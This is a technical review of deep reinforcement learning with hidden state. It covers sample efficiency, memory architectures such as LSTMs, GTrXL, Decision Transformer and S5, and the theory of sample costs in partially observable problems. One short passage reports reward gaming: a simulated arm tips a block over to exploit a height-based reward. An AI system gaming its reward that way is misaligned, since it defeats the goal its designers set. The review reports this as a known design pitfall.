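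Rare rewards make this worse, because until the agent finds one, every target is based only on estimates. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a room with ladders and hazards to fetch a key before scoring any points. DQN's average score there was zero after 38 days of play.

The network also has to learn to interpret images from the reward alone. DQN has about 1.7 million weights, and it adjusts them using only the error in its predicted score, with no labels showing which pixels are a ball. But perception can't fully explain the number of samples needed. Irpan (2018), a robotics researcher at Google, noted in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that agents took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn to control a popular set of simulated robots, even though they received the position and velocity of each joint directly.

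### OpenAI Five

OpenAI showed how far an agent could get if its designers generated more experience. Its agent, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A typical game lasts 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

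A copy of the same network controlled each of the five players. Most of the network was a single LSTM with 4,096 units, which served as its memory. The game engine supplied about 16,000 values per step describing in-game units, positions and health, so the network didn't have to learn to interpret images. Rendering images for every training game would have required many times more computation.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. By that time it had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months, or 250 years per day (OpenAI, 2019). At 7.5 steps a second, that is roughly ten trillion steps. A professional who had played eight hours a day for ten years would have a little over three years of experience.

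The designers also made the problem easier. The system handled 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written rules chose which items to buy. A reward for winning alone would have come once in 20,000 steps, so the team added rewards for events such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues considered the added rewards important to successful training.

OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which includes options, but found that the essential ingredient was scale. With enough samples, a single recurrent policy can handle a long game with many stages and a hidden map, even though nothing in its design represents the stages. The result is weaker evidence about long memory, because training passed errors back through only 16 steps, about two seconds of play, and so could not directly teach the LSTM to store a fact for use a minute later.

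Retraining from scratch was so expensive that OpenAI's team avoided it even when the game's rules changed. Over ten months, the team modified the trained network more than twenty times and continued training from there. OpenAI acknowledged that collecting experience on this scale can be impractical outside games and simulators.

### Irpan's critique and the replies to it

Irpan wrote that he told people who asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem that it couldn't, and he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. His first complaint was sample efficiency. Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combined several improvements to DQN, needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach the median human score across 57 Atari games. The original DQN had not reached it after 200 million frames.

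Irpan also argued that other methods often did better. Where an accurate simulator exists, a planner can use it to compute good actions directly. Researchers had controlled the same simulated robots this way in 2012, in close to real time and with no training. He conceded that this comparison is unfair to agents that have no model, but that matters little to someone who just wants the robot to work.

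Rewards were also hard to design. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one, and part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. Rewarding only the finished stack would remove this loophole, but the arm might then never receive a reward. Training was also unreliable. Irpan ran the same program on a simple pendulum task ten times, changing only the random numbers, and three of the runs failed. He looked for systems in commercial use and found two, both at Google.

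Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had since tackled most of these problems. There was good evidence for this on sample efficiency. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) compared published training curves and estimated that the samples needed to reach a given score on Atari had halved every 10 to 18 months. Agents have since passed the median human score on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows about two hours of play per game.

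Some of the remedies Irpan thought plausible also worked. Better hardware made simulated experience faster to generate, learned models reduced the need for real samples, and companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models already trained on text. His point about rewards has held up better, since robotics designers still write many reward functions by hand and have to watch for loopholes.

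### Nine challenges, tested one by one and together

Tessler's optimism also rested largely on clean simulations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had drawn up their list of obstacles in 2019 with real systems in mind, and in 2020 they built a test suite to measure how much most of them hurt. A journal version followed in 2021. The nine challenges are:

- learning on the real system from limited samples
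- delays in sensors, actions or rewards
- large numbers of state variables and possible actions
- safety constraints
- partial observability, including systems that change over time
- several objectives at once, or a poorly specified one
- choosing actions fast enough for the system
- learning from stored logs
- giving operators explanations

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two of the strongest agents of the time, D4PG and DMPO, on every challenge except the last. Both are model-free and off-policy, and both pair a policy network with a network that estimates the value of its actions. D4PG outputs a single action and adjusts it to increase its estimated value. DMPO outputs a probability distribution over actions, weights sampled actions by their estimated value, and trains the policy to favor the better ones.

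The four tasks were swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. The team could adjust the suite's difficulties and add them separately or together. Each agent had five training runs per task, which differed only in their random seeds, and each run lasted 30,000 episodes. At the suite's standard 1,000 steps an episode, a run used 30 million samples, which would take the warehouse robot 35 days of non-stop driving.

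To measure the cost of learning, the team used a form of regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{R^*}\Big[K R^* - \sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i\Big]$$

Here $R^*$ is the average return of the best agent at the end of training, $R_i$ is the return in episode $i$, and $K$ is the episode by which the agent regularly does about as well as that best agent. Regret is measured in episodes. An agent that earns half the best return for 2,000 episodes before converging has a regret of 1,000, the same as one that earns nothing for 1,000 episodes before converging. DMPO's regret was higher than D4PG's on all four tasks, and the team summarized the difference as almost a factor of ten. Agents with similar final scores can therefore differ greatly in how much return they lose during training.

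To test partial observability, the team simulated faulty sensors. A stuck sensor kept reporting its last value for a number of steps, while a dropped sensor reported a default value. Final performance fell significantly as either fault became longer or more frequent. At low fault levels, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones, probably because an old reading stays close to the truth for a few steps, while a default value may be far from it.

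By contrast, extra inputs of pure noise sometimes slowed learning but barely affected final scores. The agents could learn to ignore useless information but could not recover missing information. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggested that recurrent networks might help with faulty sensors, but they did not test any.

The team then combined the difficulties at three levels of severity. At the easy level, actions and observations arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late, sensors occasionally stuck or dropped out for a step, noise affected readings and actions, and a physical property of every task, such as the pole's length, varied between episodes. The agents had come close to their best scores when they faced each of these difficulties alone.

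| Combined difficulty | Agent | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D4PG | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| None | DMPO | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| Easy | D4PG | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Easy | DMPO | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1 |
| Medium | D4PG | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Medium | DMPO | 156 | 65 | 180 | 1 |
| Hard | D4PG | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |
| Hard | DMPO | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1 |

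The maximum score is 1,000. The four-legged robot held up best, probably because it is naturally stable, and the humanoid hardly ever got going.

Several of these difficulties amount to hidden state. If observations arrive and actions take effect three steps late, the agent sees where the robot was, and would need to remember its last six actions to work out where the robot will be when its next action takes effect. An unannounced change in the pole's length is also hidden, and the agent could infer it only from how the pole has been moving. Since the agents failed after 30 million samples, the scores in the table probably reflect a lack of memory more than a lack of experience. But the mixture also contains noise and other faults, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost performance a memory module would recover. It also doesn't test structured tasks, since each of its four tasks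 is a single continuous movement.

Agents can learn from stored logs when real samples are scarce, and the team tested this on four tasks. D4PG learned nothing useful from the logs on any of them. A method designed for logs, which stays close to the recorded behaviour, performed decently on the walker and the four-legged robot but failed on the other two tasks.

### Systems that interact with people

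Samples are scarcest when the agent's environment is a person. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of statistical methods, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where the agent can practise extensively in the real environment or an accurate simulator, and where the environment changes little afterwards. Both conditions held for an agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo, which trained entirely in the simulator and then raced without further learning.

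Health apps, tutoring programs and recommender systems usually meet neither condition. Patients differ from one another, and phones and habits change within a few years. Unlike in Atari games, exploration can also cut off the supply of samples, because someone who receives too many unhelpful messages may delete the app.

The survey's main example is HeartSteps, a system that uses a phone and a wearable sensor to decide when to suggest a walk. Its first version didn't learn while it ran. In a six-week trial with 44 adults, which Klasnja and colleagues published in 2019, the app sent a suggestion with 60% probability at up to five moments a day. The whole trial produced at most about 9,200 decisions, about as many as DQN makes in ten minutes of play.

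The second version did learn, for people with mildly raised blood pressure, but its designers had to simplify the problem heavily. Ideally the agent would learn how today's suggestion affects activity next week, including whether constant prompting wears people out. Estimating such delayed effects from a few noisy samples per person would have given erratic results. The designers instead estimated long-run values once, from everybody's data in the first trial, and added them to the reward as a fixed term. The deployed algorithm then learned for each person only how a suggestion changed the step count over the next 30 minutes.

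This is a contextual bandit, a form of reinforcement learning that treats each decision separately. The simplification probably introduced errors, because the first trial's participants were healthier, but it made learning feasible in the time available. The designers also kept the probability of sending a suggestion strictly between 0 and 1, giving up some immediate benefit so that the data would be useful for designing the next version.

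The sensors in such a system miss much of what matters. For example, a participant might write that a leg is sore, which step counts reveal only indirectly. Gazi and colleagues describe work in which a language model reads such reports and overrules the learned policy's suggestions. But they knew of no study in which a language model itself chose from a fixed set of actions, reasoning step by step, in a live system with real users.

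Clinical trials of learning systems have been small. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024), Lauffenburger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people with type 2 diabetes to receive either text messages that a learning algorithm adapted to each person or no messages. Electronic pill bottles recorded whether they took their medicine. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the group that received messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). Because the control group received no messages, the trial can't separate the effect of the learning from the effect of being reminded.

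## Recurrent networks and transformers as memory, 2015 to 2023

By the time Dulac-Arnold and colleagues published their tests in 2020, other researchers had been adding memory modules to deep reinforcement learning agents for five years. Most of the modules came from work on language, where the training data are fixed. In reinforcement learning the data come from the agent's own behaviour and change as it changes, and several designs worked poorly until researchers adapted them to this.

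### Recurrent DQN and flickering games

An early design, introduced in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015), made only small changes to DQN. It replaced one of the network's layers with an LSTM of the same size and took one frame per step instead of four, so the network had to infer velocities from what the LSTM had stored.

For each update, the program picked a random point in a stored episode, set the LSTM's state to zero, ran the network over ten consecutive steps and adjusted the weights to reduce the errors.

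Four frames reveal nearly everything in standard Atari games, so Hausknecht and Stone made the games harder by blanking each screen with probability one half. An agent needs at least two visible frames to judge a ball's velocity. Four consecutive frames include at least two visible ones only 69% of the time, while ten do so 99% of the time. On this flickering Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the recurrent agent averaged 12.1 and DQN averaged −9.9.

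Across ten flickering games, the difference between the two agents was statistically significant only in Pong, where the recurrent agent did better, and in Beam Rider, where it scored 618 to DQN's 1,686. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence had no systematic benefit over stacking frames. When both agents trained on normal screens and then played the flickering versions, however, the recurrent agent kept a larger share of its score at every level of flicker.

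Ten steps of Atari play last about two-thirds of a second, so these tests couldn't show whether the agent would remember anything for longer. Longer sequences also slowed training. A pass took 14 milliseconds for DQN with four frames, 77 for the recurrent network over ten steps and 205 over thirty.

Many later agents use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has fewer gates than an LSTM. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write its update as

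$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(W o_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$ combines the new observation with the old state, using learned weights $W$, $U$ and $b$. The new state $h_t$ is a mixture of the old state and the candidate. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network computes the gates $r_t$ and $z_t$, whose entries are between 0 and 1, from the observation and the old state. Where $z_t$ is near 0, the GRU keeps the old state.

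Small losses at each step add up over a long episode. If $z_t$ is 0.01 at every step, 37% of a stored value survives 100 steps, but almost nothing survives 1,200 steps, which is how long the warehouse robot has to remember a shelf. To keep half of the value for that long, $z_t$ has to stay below about 0.0006.

### Stale states in the replay buffer

A recurrent network needs a starting state whenever it trains on a sequence of stored experience. Hausknecht and Stone set this state to zero, which is wrong for any sequence that begins in the middle of an episode. When the agent is acting, its state at step 1,000 reflects the previous 999 steps, and a network that always starts from zero in training gets little training in using such a state.

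The program could instead record the agent's recurrent state along with each sample. But the network's weights change during training, so a state that came from last week's weights may mean something different to today's network. In 2019, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied this staleness and combined two fixes in an agent called R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN):

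1. The program stores short sequences of samples, along with the recurrent state at the start of each sequence.
2. Before training on a sequence, it runs the current network over the first few dozen steps without learning from them. This warm-up, known as burn-in, replaces most of the stale state with one that the current weights have produced.
3. It then updates the weights using only the remaining steps.

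R2D2 quadrupled the previous best score on a benchmark of 57 Atari games and exceeded the human reference score in 52 of them, using the same architecture and hyperparameters for every game. It trained on billions of frames, so the gain was in final performance and provides little evidence about learning from scarce data.

Kapturowski and colleagues suggested that training a recurrent network also improves how the agent represents images, which would help even when the screen shows everything the agent needs. Few Atari games need a long memory, so R2D2's scores are better evidence for its training method than for long-term recall.

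### External memory and gated transformers

*Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) describes two other limits of recurrent networks. They process a sequence one step at a time, which slows training, and they have to compress the whole history into a state of fixed size.

MERLIN, which DeepMind published in 2018, eased the second limit by giving the agent a separate table to write to and read from. Training this memory on rewards alone was not enough, so DeepMind added an auxiliary prediction loss. MERLIN performed well, but similar designs did not spread widely, perhaps because they are complicated to build.

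A transformer keeps a record of each past step in its window and looks up the relevant ones. From each step $j$ it computes a key $k_j$, which works like a label, and a value $v_j$, which holds the content. The current step $t$ produces a query $q_t$, and the output is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}\, v_j$$

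This formula does not give a step less weight because it is older. If the warehouse robot returns to shelf 4, its query can match the key from its last visit as easily after 1,000 steps as after ten. The output of one such layer is the input to the next.

Transformers were already succeeding in language, but *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song et al., 2019) found that the standard transformer failed almost completely as an agent's memory. The test was DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, where a random policy scores 0 and a person scores 100. After 10 billion steps, an LSTM agent scored 99.3 and the standard transformer scored 5.0.

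Parisotto and colleagues traced the failure of standard transformers in reinforcement learning to the way each layer combines its input with its output. A standard transformer adds the two and then rescales the sum, which is called layer normalisation. With 12 layers and two such operations in each, the current observation is rescaled 24 times before it reaches the policy. Parisotto and colleagues moved the rescaling to the side branch that computes the attention, which leaves a direct path from input to output. They suggest that the new layers contribute almost nothing at the start of training, so the agent begins with a policy that reacts to the current observation. It can then learn basic behaviours such as walking before it learns to use memory.

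The reordered version beat the LSTM, but on a separate maze task its training diverged in 4 of 25 randomly chosen settings. The final design, Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), also replaces each addition of a layer's input to its output with a GRU-style gate that mixes the two. At the start of training, the gate passes about 88% of the input through unchanged. None of GTrXL's 25 runs diverged.

| Memory module | DMLab-30 score | Parameters |
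|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.3 | 9 million |
| Plain transformer | 5.0 | 29 million |
| Reordered transformer | 107.0 | 29 million |
| GTrXL, half width | 111.5 | 22 million |
| GTrXL | 117.6 | 66 million |
| MERLIN, after 100 billion steps | 115.2 | not given |

The half-width version scored higher than the reordered transformer despite having fewer parameters, so size alone does not explain the gain. A variant whose gate dampened the direct path scored only 51.2, which supports the explanation about reactive policies. GTrXL's advantage over the LSTM was largest on tasks that needed memory.

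GTrXL stored the last 512 steps in each of 12 layers. Each record stored in an upper layer contains information from the 512 steps before it, so the network could in principle use up to $12 \times 512 = 6{,}144$ steps, about ten minutes for the warehouse robot. But 10 billion steps of training would take that robot 32 years.

### What conditioning on return does

GTrXL used a transformer as the memory inside an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) trained a transformer to predict actions in stored logs, much as a language model predicts the next word, without a value function or the usual reinforcement learning updates.

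The log supplies three items per step: the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The network receives the last $K$ steps and learns to predict the recorded action. Because the recorded actions are fixed, the training targets do not shift as DQN's do. To use the trained network, the operator chooses a target return. The network picks an action that fits the target return and the current state, the program lowers the target return by any reward received, and the cycle repeats.

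In the warehouse logs, every step of a successful order would have a return-to-go of 1 until the delivery, and every step of a failed order would have 0. Setting the target to 1 therefore requests the actions typical of successful orders. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal result as a family of policies, one for each target return. In practice, the return achieved matches the return requested less closely. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the first target above the highest possible return to get better behaviour.

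Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on logs of simulated walking and running, with scores scaled so that an expert's is 100. It averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, the strongest value-based method in the comparison, and 46.4 for a network that copied the logged actions. Results were mixed on four Atari games, where the training data was 1% of what a DQN agent had collected. Decision Transformer beat conservative Q-learning on Breakout, 268 to 211, but lost on Qbert, 15 to 104.

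They also trained networks to copy only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, ranked by return, to find out what the conditioning contributed. Where data were plentiful, copying the right fraction did about as well as Decision Transformer. On one of the walking data sets, copying the best 25% scored 80.9 and Decision Transformer scored 74.0. Conditioning on return therefore seems to work largely by selecting good behaviour from a mixed log. Choosing the right fraction to copy requires test runs, though, which Decision Transformer avoids by training on all the data.

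The main weakness of conditioning on return-to-go is that it does not lead the network to combine the good parts of different failed attempts. Suppose one logged order has an excellent search followed by a dropped box, and another has a clumsy search, a wrong item and perfect packing. Both orders failed, so every step in both has a return-to-go of 0, and setting the target to 1 does not lead the network to join the good search to the good packing. A value-based method can do so because it estimates the value of the intermediate state from other orders that passed through it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem trajectory stitching and treats it as the method's central limitation. Return-to-go also doesn't separate skill from luck, since a careless order that happened to succeed still gets a 1.

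Decision Transformer's memory is limited to its context window. Chen and colleagues used a window of 30 steps for most of the Atari games, which would cover three seconds for the warehouse robot. *Decision Titan* (2026) adds a long-term memory to get past this limit.

### State-space models

A transformer can process all the steps of a training sequence at once, but it becomes slower to run as its window grows. A GRU is cheap to run but slow to train, because it cannot start on a step before it has finished the one before. State-space models are cheap to run and can also train in parallel, because they drop the nonlinear gates from the state update. The linear recurrent unit, a simple member of the family, has the update

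$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B o_t$$

where $B$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries all have a size below 1. Each entry of the state decays at its own rate. An entry with a rate of 0.999 keeps 30% of its content over 1,200 steps. Unlike a GRU's gate, the rate does not depend on what the agent observes, so the network has to make selective decisions elsewhere, in the nonlinear layers between one recurrence and the next.

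Linear updates can be merged before the starting state is known. For example, a state with one entry might be halved at each step before an input is added. If the state starts at zero and the inputs add 4, 2, 6 and 8, it becomes 4, 4, 8 and then 12. Alternatively, one processor can merge the first two steps into "multiply by 0.25 and add 4" while another merges the last two into "multiply by 0.25 and add 11". Applying these rules in turn to the starting state gives 4 and then $0.25 \times 4 + 11 = 12$. With enough processors, a sequence of 1,024 steps takes about ten rounds of merging.

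Reinforcement learning programs often cut experience into segments of fixed length, and one segment may contain the end of one episode and the start of the next. The agent has to clear its memory at the boundary, or it would carry facts from one episode, such as a warehouse order, into the next. A GRU resets its state there, but early state-space models could not, because they processed the whole segment with one fixed filter.

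In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) solved this for the S5 model by attaching a reset flag to each step. When the program merges two blocks and the later one contains a reset, it discards the earlier block. If a new episode began at the third step of the example, the merged result would be 11 instead of 12, because the first two inputs no longer count. Lu and colleagues proved that the order of merging still doesn't affect the answer, so training remains parallel.

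S5 and a GRU performed similarly on four of the five hard tasks tested from POPGym, a collection of small memory tests. Those four tasks hide or corrupt the readings of a simple pole or pendulum. The fifth asks the agent to repeat what it saw a fixed number of steps earlier. On that task, S5 scored 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.46 for the GRU and 0.19 for the best earlier result. S5 also ran more than six times as fast as the GRU.

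In another experiment, the agent had 16 consecutive attempts at balancing a pole, with its sensors and controls scrambled in a new way at the start of each set. It had to work out the scrambling from its own history, over as many as 6,400 steps. S5 did better than the GRU and still performed well when Lu and colleagues extended the test to 32 attempts, while the GRU's performance declined.

The speed gain applies to training on the collected data, but the agent still has to act one step at a time. Lu and colleagues found little speed advantage where short training sequences are enough.

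### Cost and reach compared

| Memory module | What the agent stores | Computation per action | Training on a long sequence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame stack (DQN) | last 4 frames | fixed | no sequence needed | 4 steps |
| LSTM or GRU | fixed-size state | fixed | one step after another; cost proportional to length | no hard limit, but old content fades |
| Transformer | one record per step in its window | grows with the window | all steps at once; cost grows with the square of length | the window, or several windows across layers |
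| State-space model | fixed-size state | fixed | in parallel; cost proportional to length | no hard limit, but old content fades |

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small three-layer transformer that keeps its full history stores another 6 kilobytes at every step. For the warehouse robot, that is about 18 megabytes over a five-minute order, which is easy to manage, and about 5 gigabytes after a day without clearing the memory. A GRU's state stays the same size.

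Cutting the context window limits computation but loses everything before the cut. This matters most for facts that the agent sees only once. A robot that has forgotten which shelves it checked can spend time checking them again, but it cannot recover an instruction that appeared on a screen only at the start of the order.

### A well-tuned recurrent agent

By 2021 researchers had proposed many specialised methods for particular kinds of hidden state, and papers routinely reported that they beat a plain recurrent agent. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, suspected that the plain agents had been badly set up. They tuned one carefully and ran it on the tasks that six specialised methods had used, 21 in all:

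- eight simulated robots with either their positions or their velocities hidden
- six tasks in which the goal or the conditions changed between episodes without notice
- three robots with unknown friction and density
- two tasks that tested adaptation to unfamiliar physical conditions
- two games with long-delayed rewards

"Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs" (Ni et al., 2022) tested a recurrent agent that matched or beat specialised methods on 18 of 21 tasks. On two games with delayed rewards, it needed about a hundredth as many samples as a specialised recurrent agent. It lost on two tasks in which a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to find out which way to run. Ni and colleagues attributed this to their off-policy learning algorithm, which also did worse on those tasks when no information was hidden.

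Several design choices strongly affected performance. Many earlier agents used one recurrent network for both the policy (the actor) and the value estimate (the critic). In two simple tests this design failed to learn, probably because the critic's much larger error signals dominated the actor's. Changing the learning algorithm alone raised the score on one task from 311 to 2,124. Giving the network past rewards as well as observations improved the score on another by a factor of 1.3. The choice between LSTM and GRU hardly mattered.

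The best length for training sequences varied by task. Sixty-four steps was a good default, but shortening them to 5 steps more than doubled the score on a walking robot task with hidden positions, while lengthening them to 400 improved the score on another task.

The comparison partly favoured the recurrent agent, because Ni and colleagues chose its best configuration separately for each benchmark and took some of the competing scores from earlier papers. The recurrent agent also took 17.5 times as long as one specialised method to run the same number of simulated steps. Still, many reported advantages of complicated memory methods had evidently come from comparisons with weak baselines.

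### Memory without credit assignment

The 21 tasks also turned out to need less memory than their variety suggests. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues later estimated in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) that the robot tasks with hidden velocities require only the last two observations, and those with hidden positions only a short history. Standard Atari games and robot simulators need very little memory too, so good scores on them could not show why transformers helped.

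The paper separates two quantities that earlier tests had often mixed:

- Memory length is the number of recent steps the agent needs to look back on in order to act as well as if it had the full history.
- Credit assignment length is the number of future steps that must pass before the best action earns visibly more than the alternatives.

If the only reward comes at the end of an episode of $T$ steps, the credit assignment length is $T$. For the warehouse robot it would be about 3,000. Bakker's 2001 T-maze has both a long memory length and a long credit assignment length, so an agent might fail because of either one.

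Ni and colleagues built two versions of the T-maze to test memory and credit assignment separately. In the passive version, the agent sees the signal at the first step and receives a small penalty whenever it fails to move forward. This gives it immediate feedback on each move, so the only long-range demand is remembering the signal. In the active version, the agent must first make a detour to see the signal, and the detour is rewarded only at the far end. The agent therefore has to remember the signal and also learn that the detour was worth making.

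Transformer agents solved the passive maze at memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps, or two and a half minutes for the warehouse robot. Bakker's LSTM agent had managed about 50. But replacing an LSTM with a transformer did not improve long-term credit assignment in tests that included active mazes of up to 500 steps. Transformers also struggled on some tasks with only short dependencies, where they needed more data.

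This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who reported that Decision Transformer did well on a task in which an agent has to pick up a key long before it reaches a door. But Decision Transformer trains on finished episodes, in which every step is already labeled with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step onward. The agents in the 2023 tests had to learn from reward as it arrived, using ordinary value updates. A transformer can help such an agent recall that it picked up a key, but the agent still has to learn that picking it up was useful.

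Later work sometimes overstates the finding. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues say it shows that transformers cannot assign credit correctly, but the 2023 paper found only that they were no better at it than LSTMs. Both papers also reflect the algorithms and tasks of their time. Wang, Xue and colleagues point to 2025 results in which switching from tasks with a fixed end to tasks that continue indefinitely reversed the ranking of recurrent and transformer agents. Wang, He and Jin found that a recurrent memory with random, untrained weights often does as well as a trained one.

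## Why hidden state costs samples, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, theorists have worked out how many samples an agent needs to learn which actions lead to reward when part of the state is hidden. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with episode length, even if the agent has perfect memory and unlimited computing power. This problem is therefore separate from the computational difficulty of planning with a known model.

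### A lock with no feedback

*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) proved this with a problem that works like a combination lock. The lock has two hidden states, good and bad, and starts in the good one. At each step, one action keeps it good, and any other action makes it bad for the rest of the episode. The observation shows only the step number, so it doesn't reveal the state, and the reward comes after the last action.

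With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are $4^{20}$ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. A failed attempt rules out only one of them, because the agent can't tell at which step it went wrong. If the right sequence always opens the lock, a learner that tries sequences in random order needs 550 billion attempts on average. At two seconds per attempt, this would take the warehouse robot 35,000 years. The attempts add up to 11 trillion samples, roughly as many as OpenAI Five used to learn Dota 2. A simulator running at Isaac Lab's 900,000 steps a second would need about 141 days, but adding five steps to the lock would raise that to nearly 500 years.

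The version in the proof is harder because its reward is noisy. The right sequence is rewarded with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and every other sequence with probability $1/2$. With $K$ actions and $H$ steps, learning requires a number of episodes at least proportional to $K^H/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the 20-step lock takes at least 1.5 trillion episodes for a two-in-three chance of finding the right sequence.

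An agent that could see the state of a noise-free lock would fail at most 60 times, because each failure would rule out one action at a known step, and each of the 20 steps has three wrong actions.

The best policy for the lock is a fixed list of 20 actions, so a better memory wouldn't help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that the bound still holds if the learner considers only policies without memory. It also holds if the learner starts with a list of candidate value functions that includes the correct one. The lock takes many samples to learn because nothing the agent sees before the end depends on whether it is doing well.

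### When observations reveal the state

The emission matrix describes how much observations reveal. It has a row for each observation and a column for each hidden state, and each entry is the probability of that observation in that state. Suppose the lock had a sensor that reads "good" or "bad" and is right with probability $p$. Its emission matrix would be

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} p & 1-p \\ 1-p & p \end{pmatrix}$$

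At $p = 0.5$ the two columns are identical and the sensor is useless, as in the original lock.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, call a problem weakly revealing if, at every step, the $S$-th largest singular value of the emission matrix is at least some $\alpha > 0$, where $S$ is the number of hidden states. The distance between two probability distributions over hidden states then shrinks by at most a factor of $\alpha$ when they are mapped to distributions over observations. For the sensor above, $\alpha$ is $2p - 1$.

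A learner that knows it faces a noise-free lock with such a sensor can find the sequence one step at a time. It plays the actions it has already chosen, tries each of the four actions for the next step many times, and keeps the one after which the sensor reads "good" most often. The table shows roughly how many tries make a mistake unlikely.

| Sensor accuracy | $\alpha$ | Tries per action | Attempts in all | Time for the warehouse robot |
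|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 20 | 1,600 | 53 minutes |
| 51% | 0.02 | 20,000 | 1.6 million | 37 days |
| 50% | 0 | none helps | 550 billion on average | 35,000 years |

Even a nearly uninformative sensor removes the exponential growth, but the price rises steeply as $\alpha$ shrinks, roughly as $1/\alpha^2$.

It isn't enough for every pair of states to look different, because different mixtures of states can still look the same. Suppose one state always shows a red light, a second always shows green, and a third shows each colour half the time. An even mixture of the first two produces the same distribution of observations as the third. The emission matrix has only two rows for three states, so its third singular value is zero. Liu and colleagues' condition excludes such cases because it requires mixtures of states, as well as single states, to be distinguishable.

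A general learning algorithm can't assume that the environment is a lock. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of the models of the environment that explain the data almost as well as the best one. Before each episode, it picks the model in the set that predicts the highest achievable reward and follows that model's best policy. Either the prediction is accurate and the policy is good, or the new data are evidence against the model and the algorithm eventually discards it. In a weakly revealing problem, the number of episodes this takes is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the length of the episode and $1/\alpha$.

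Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, give the best known bound explicitly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy is at most

$$\frac{S^2 O A\,(1 + SA/O)\,H^3}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2}$$

where $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of actions and observations. Doubling the length of the episode multiplies this by 8, whereas doubling the length of the original lock squares the number of sequences. The formula gives about 200 million episodes for the lock with the 90% sensor and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, far above the 1,600 in the table, so it is a guide to how the cost grows and a poor forecast of the cost itself. Chen and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\alpha^2$ for problems of this kind in general.

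Some problems have more hidden states than observations, so a single observation can't tell all the states apart. Liu and colleagues extended their condition to sequences of $m$ observations, with the agent acting in between. The bound then contains $A^m$ in place of $A$, and they proved that a factor of $A^{m-1}$ is unavoidable. With four actions, $A^m$ is about 1,000 if it takes five steps to identify the state, and about a million if it takes ten. In the warehouse, the hidden fact may be which shelf holds the item, and the robot might have to drive for a minute, or 600 steps, to see it. The factor is then $4^{600}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

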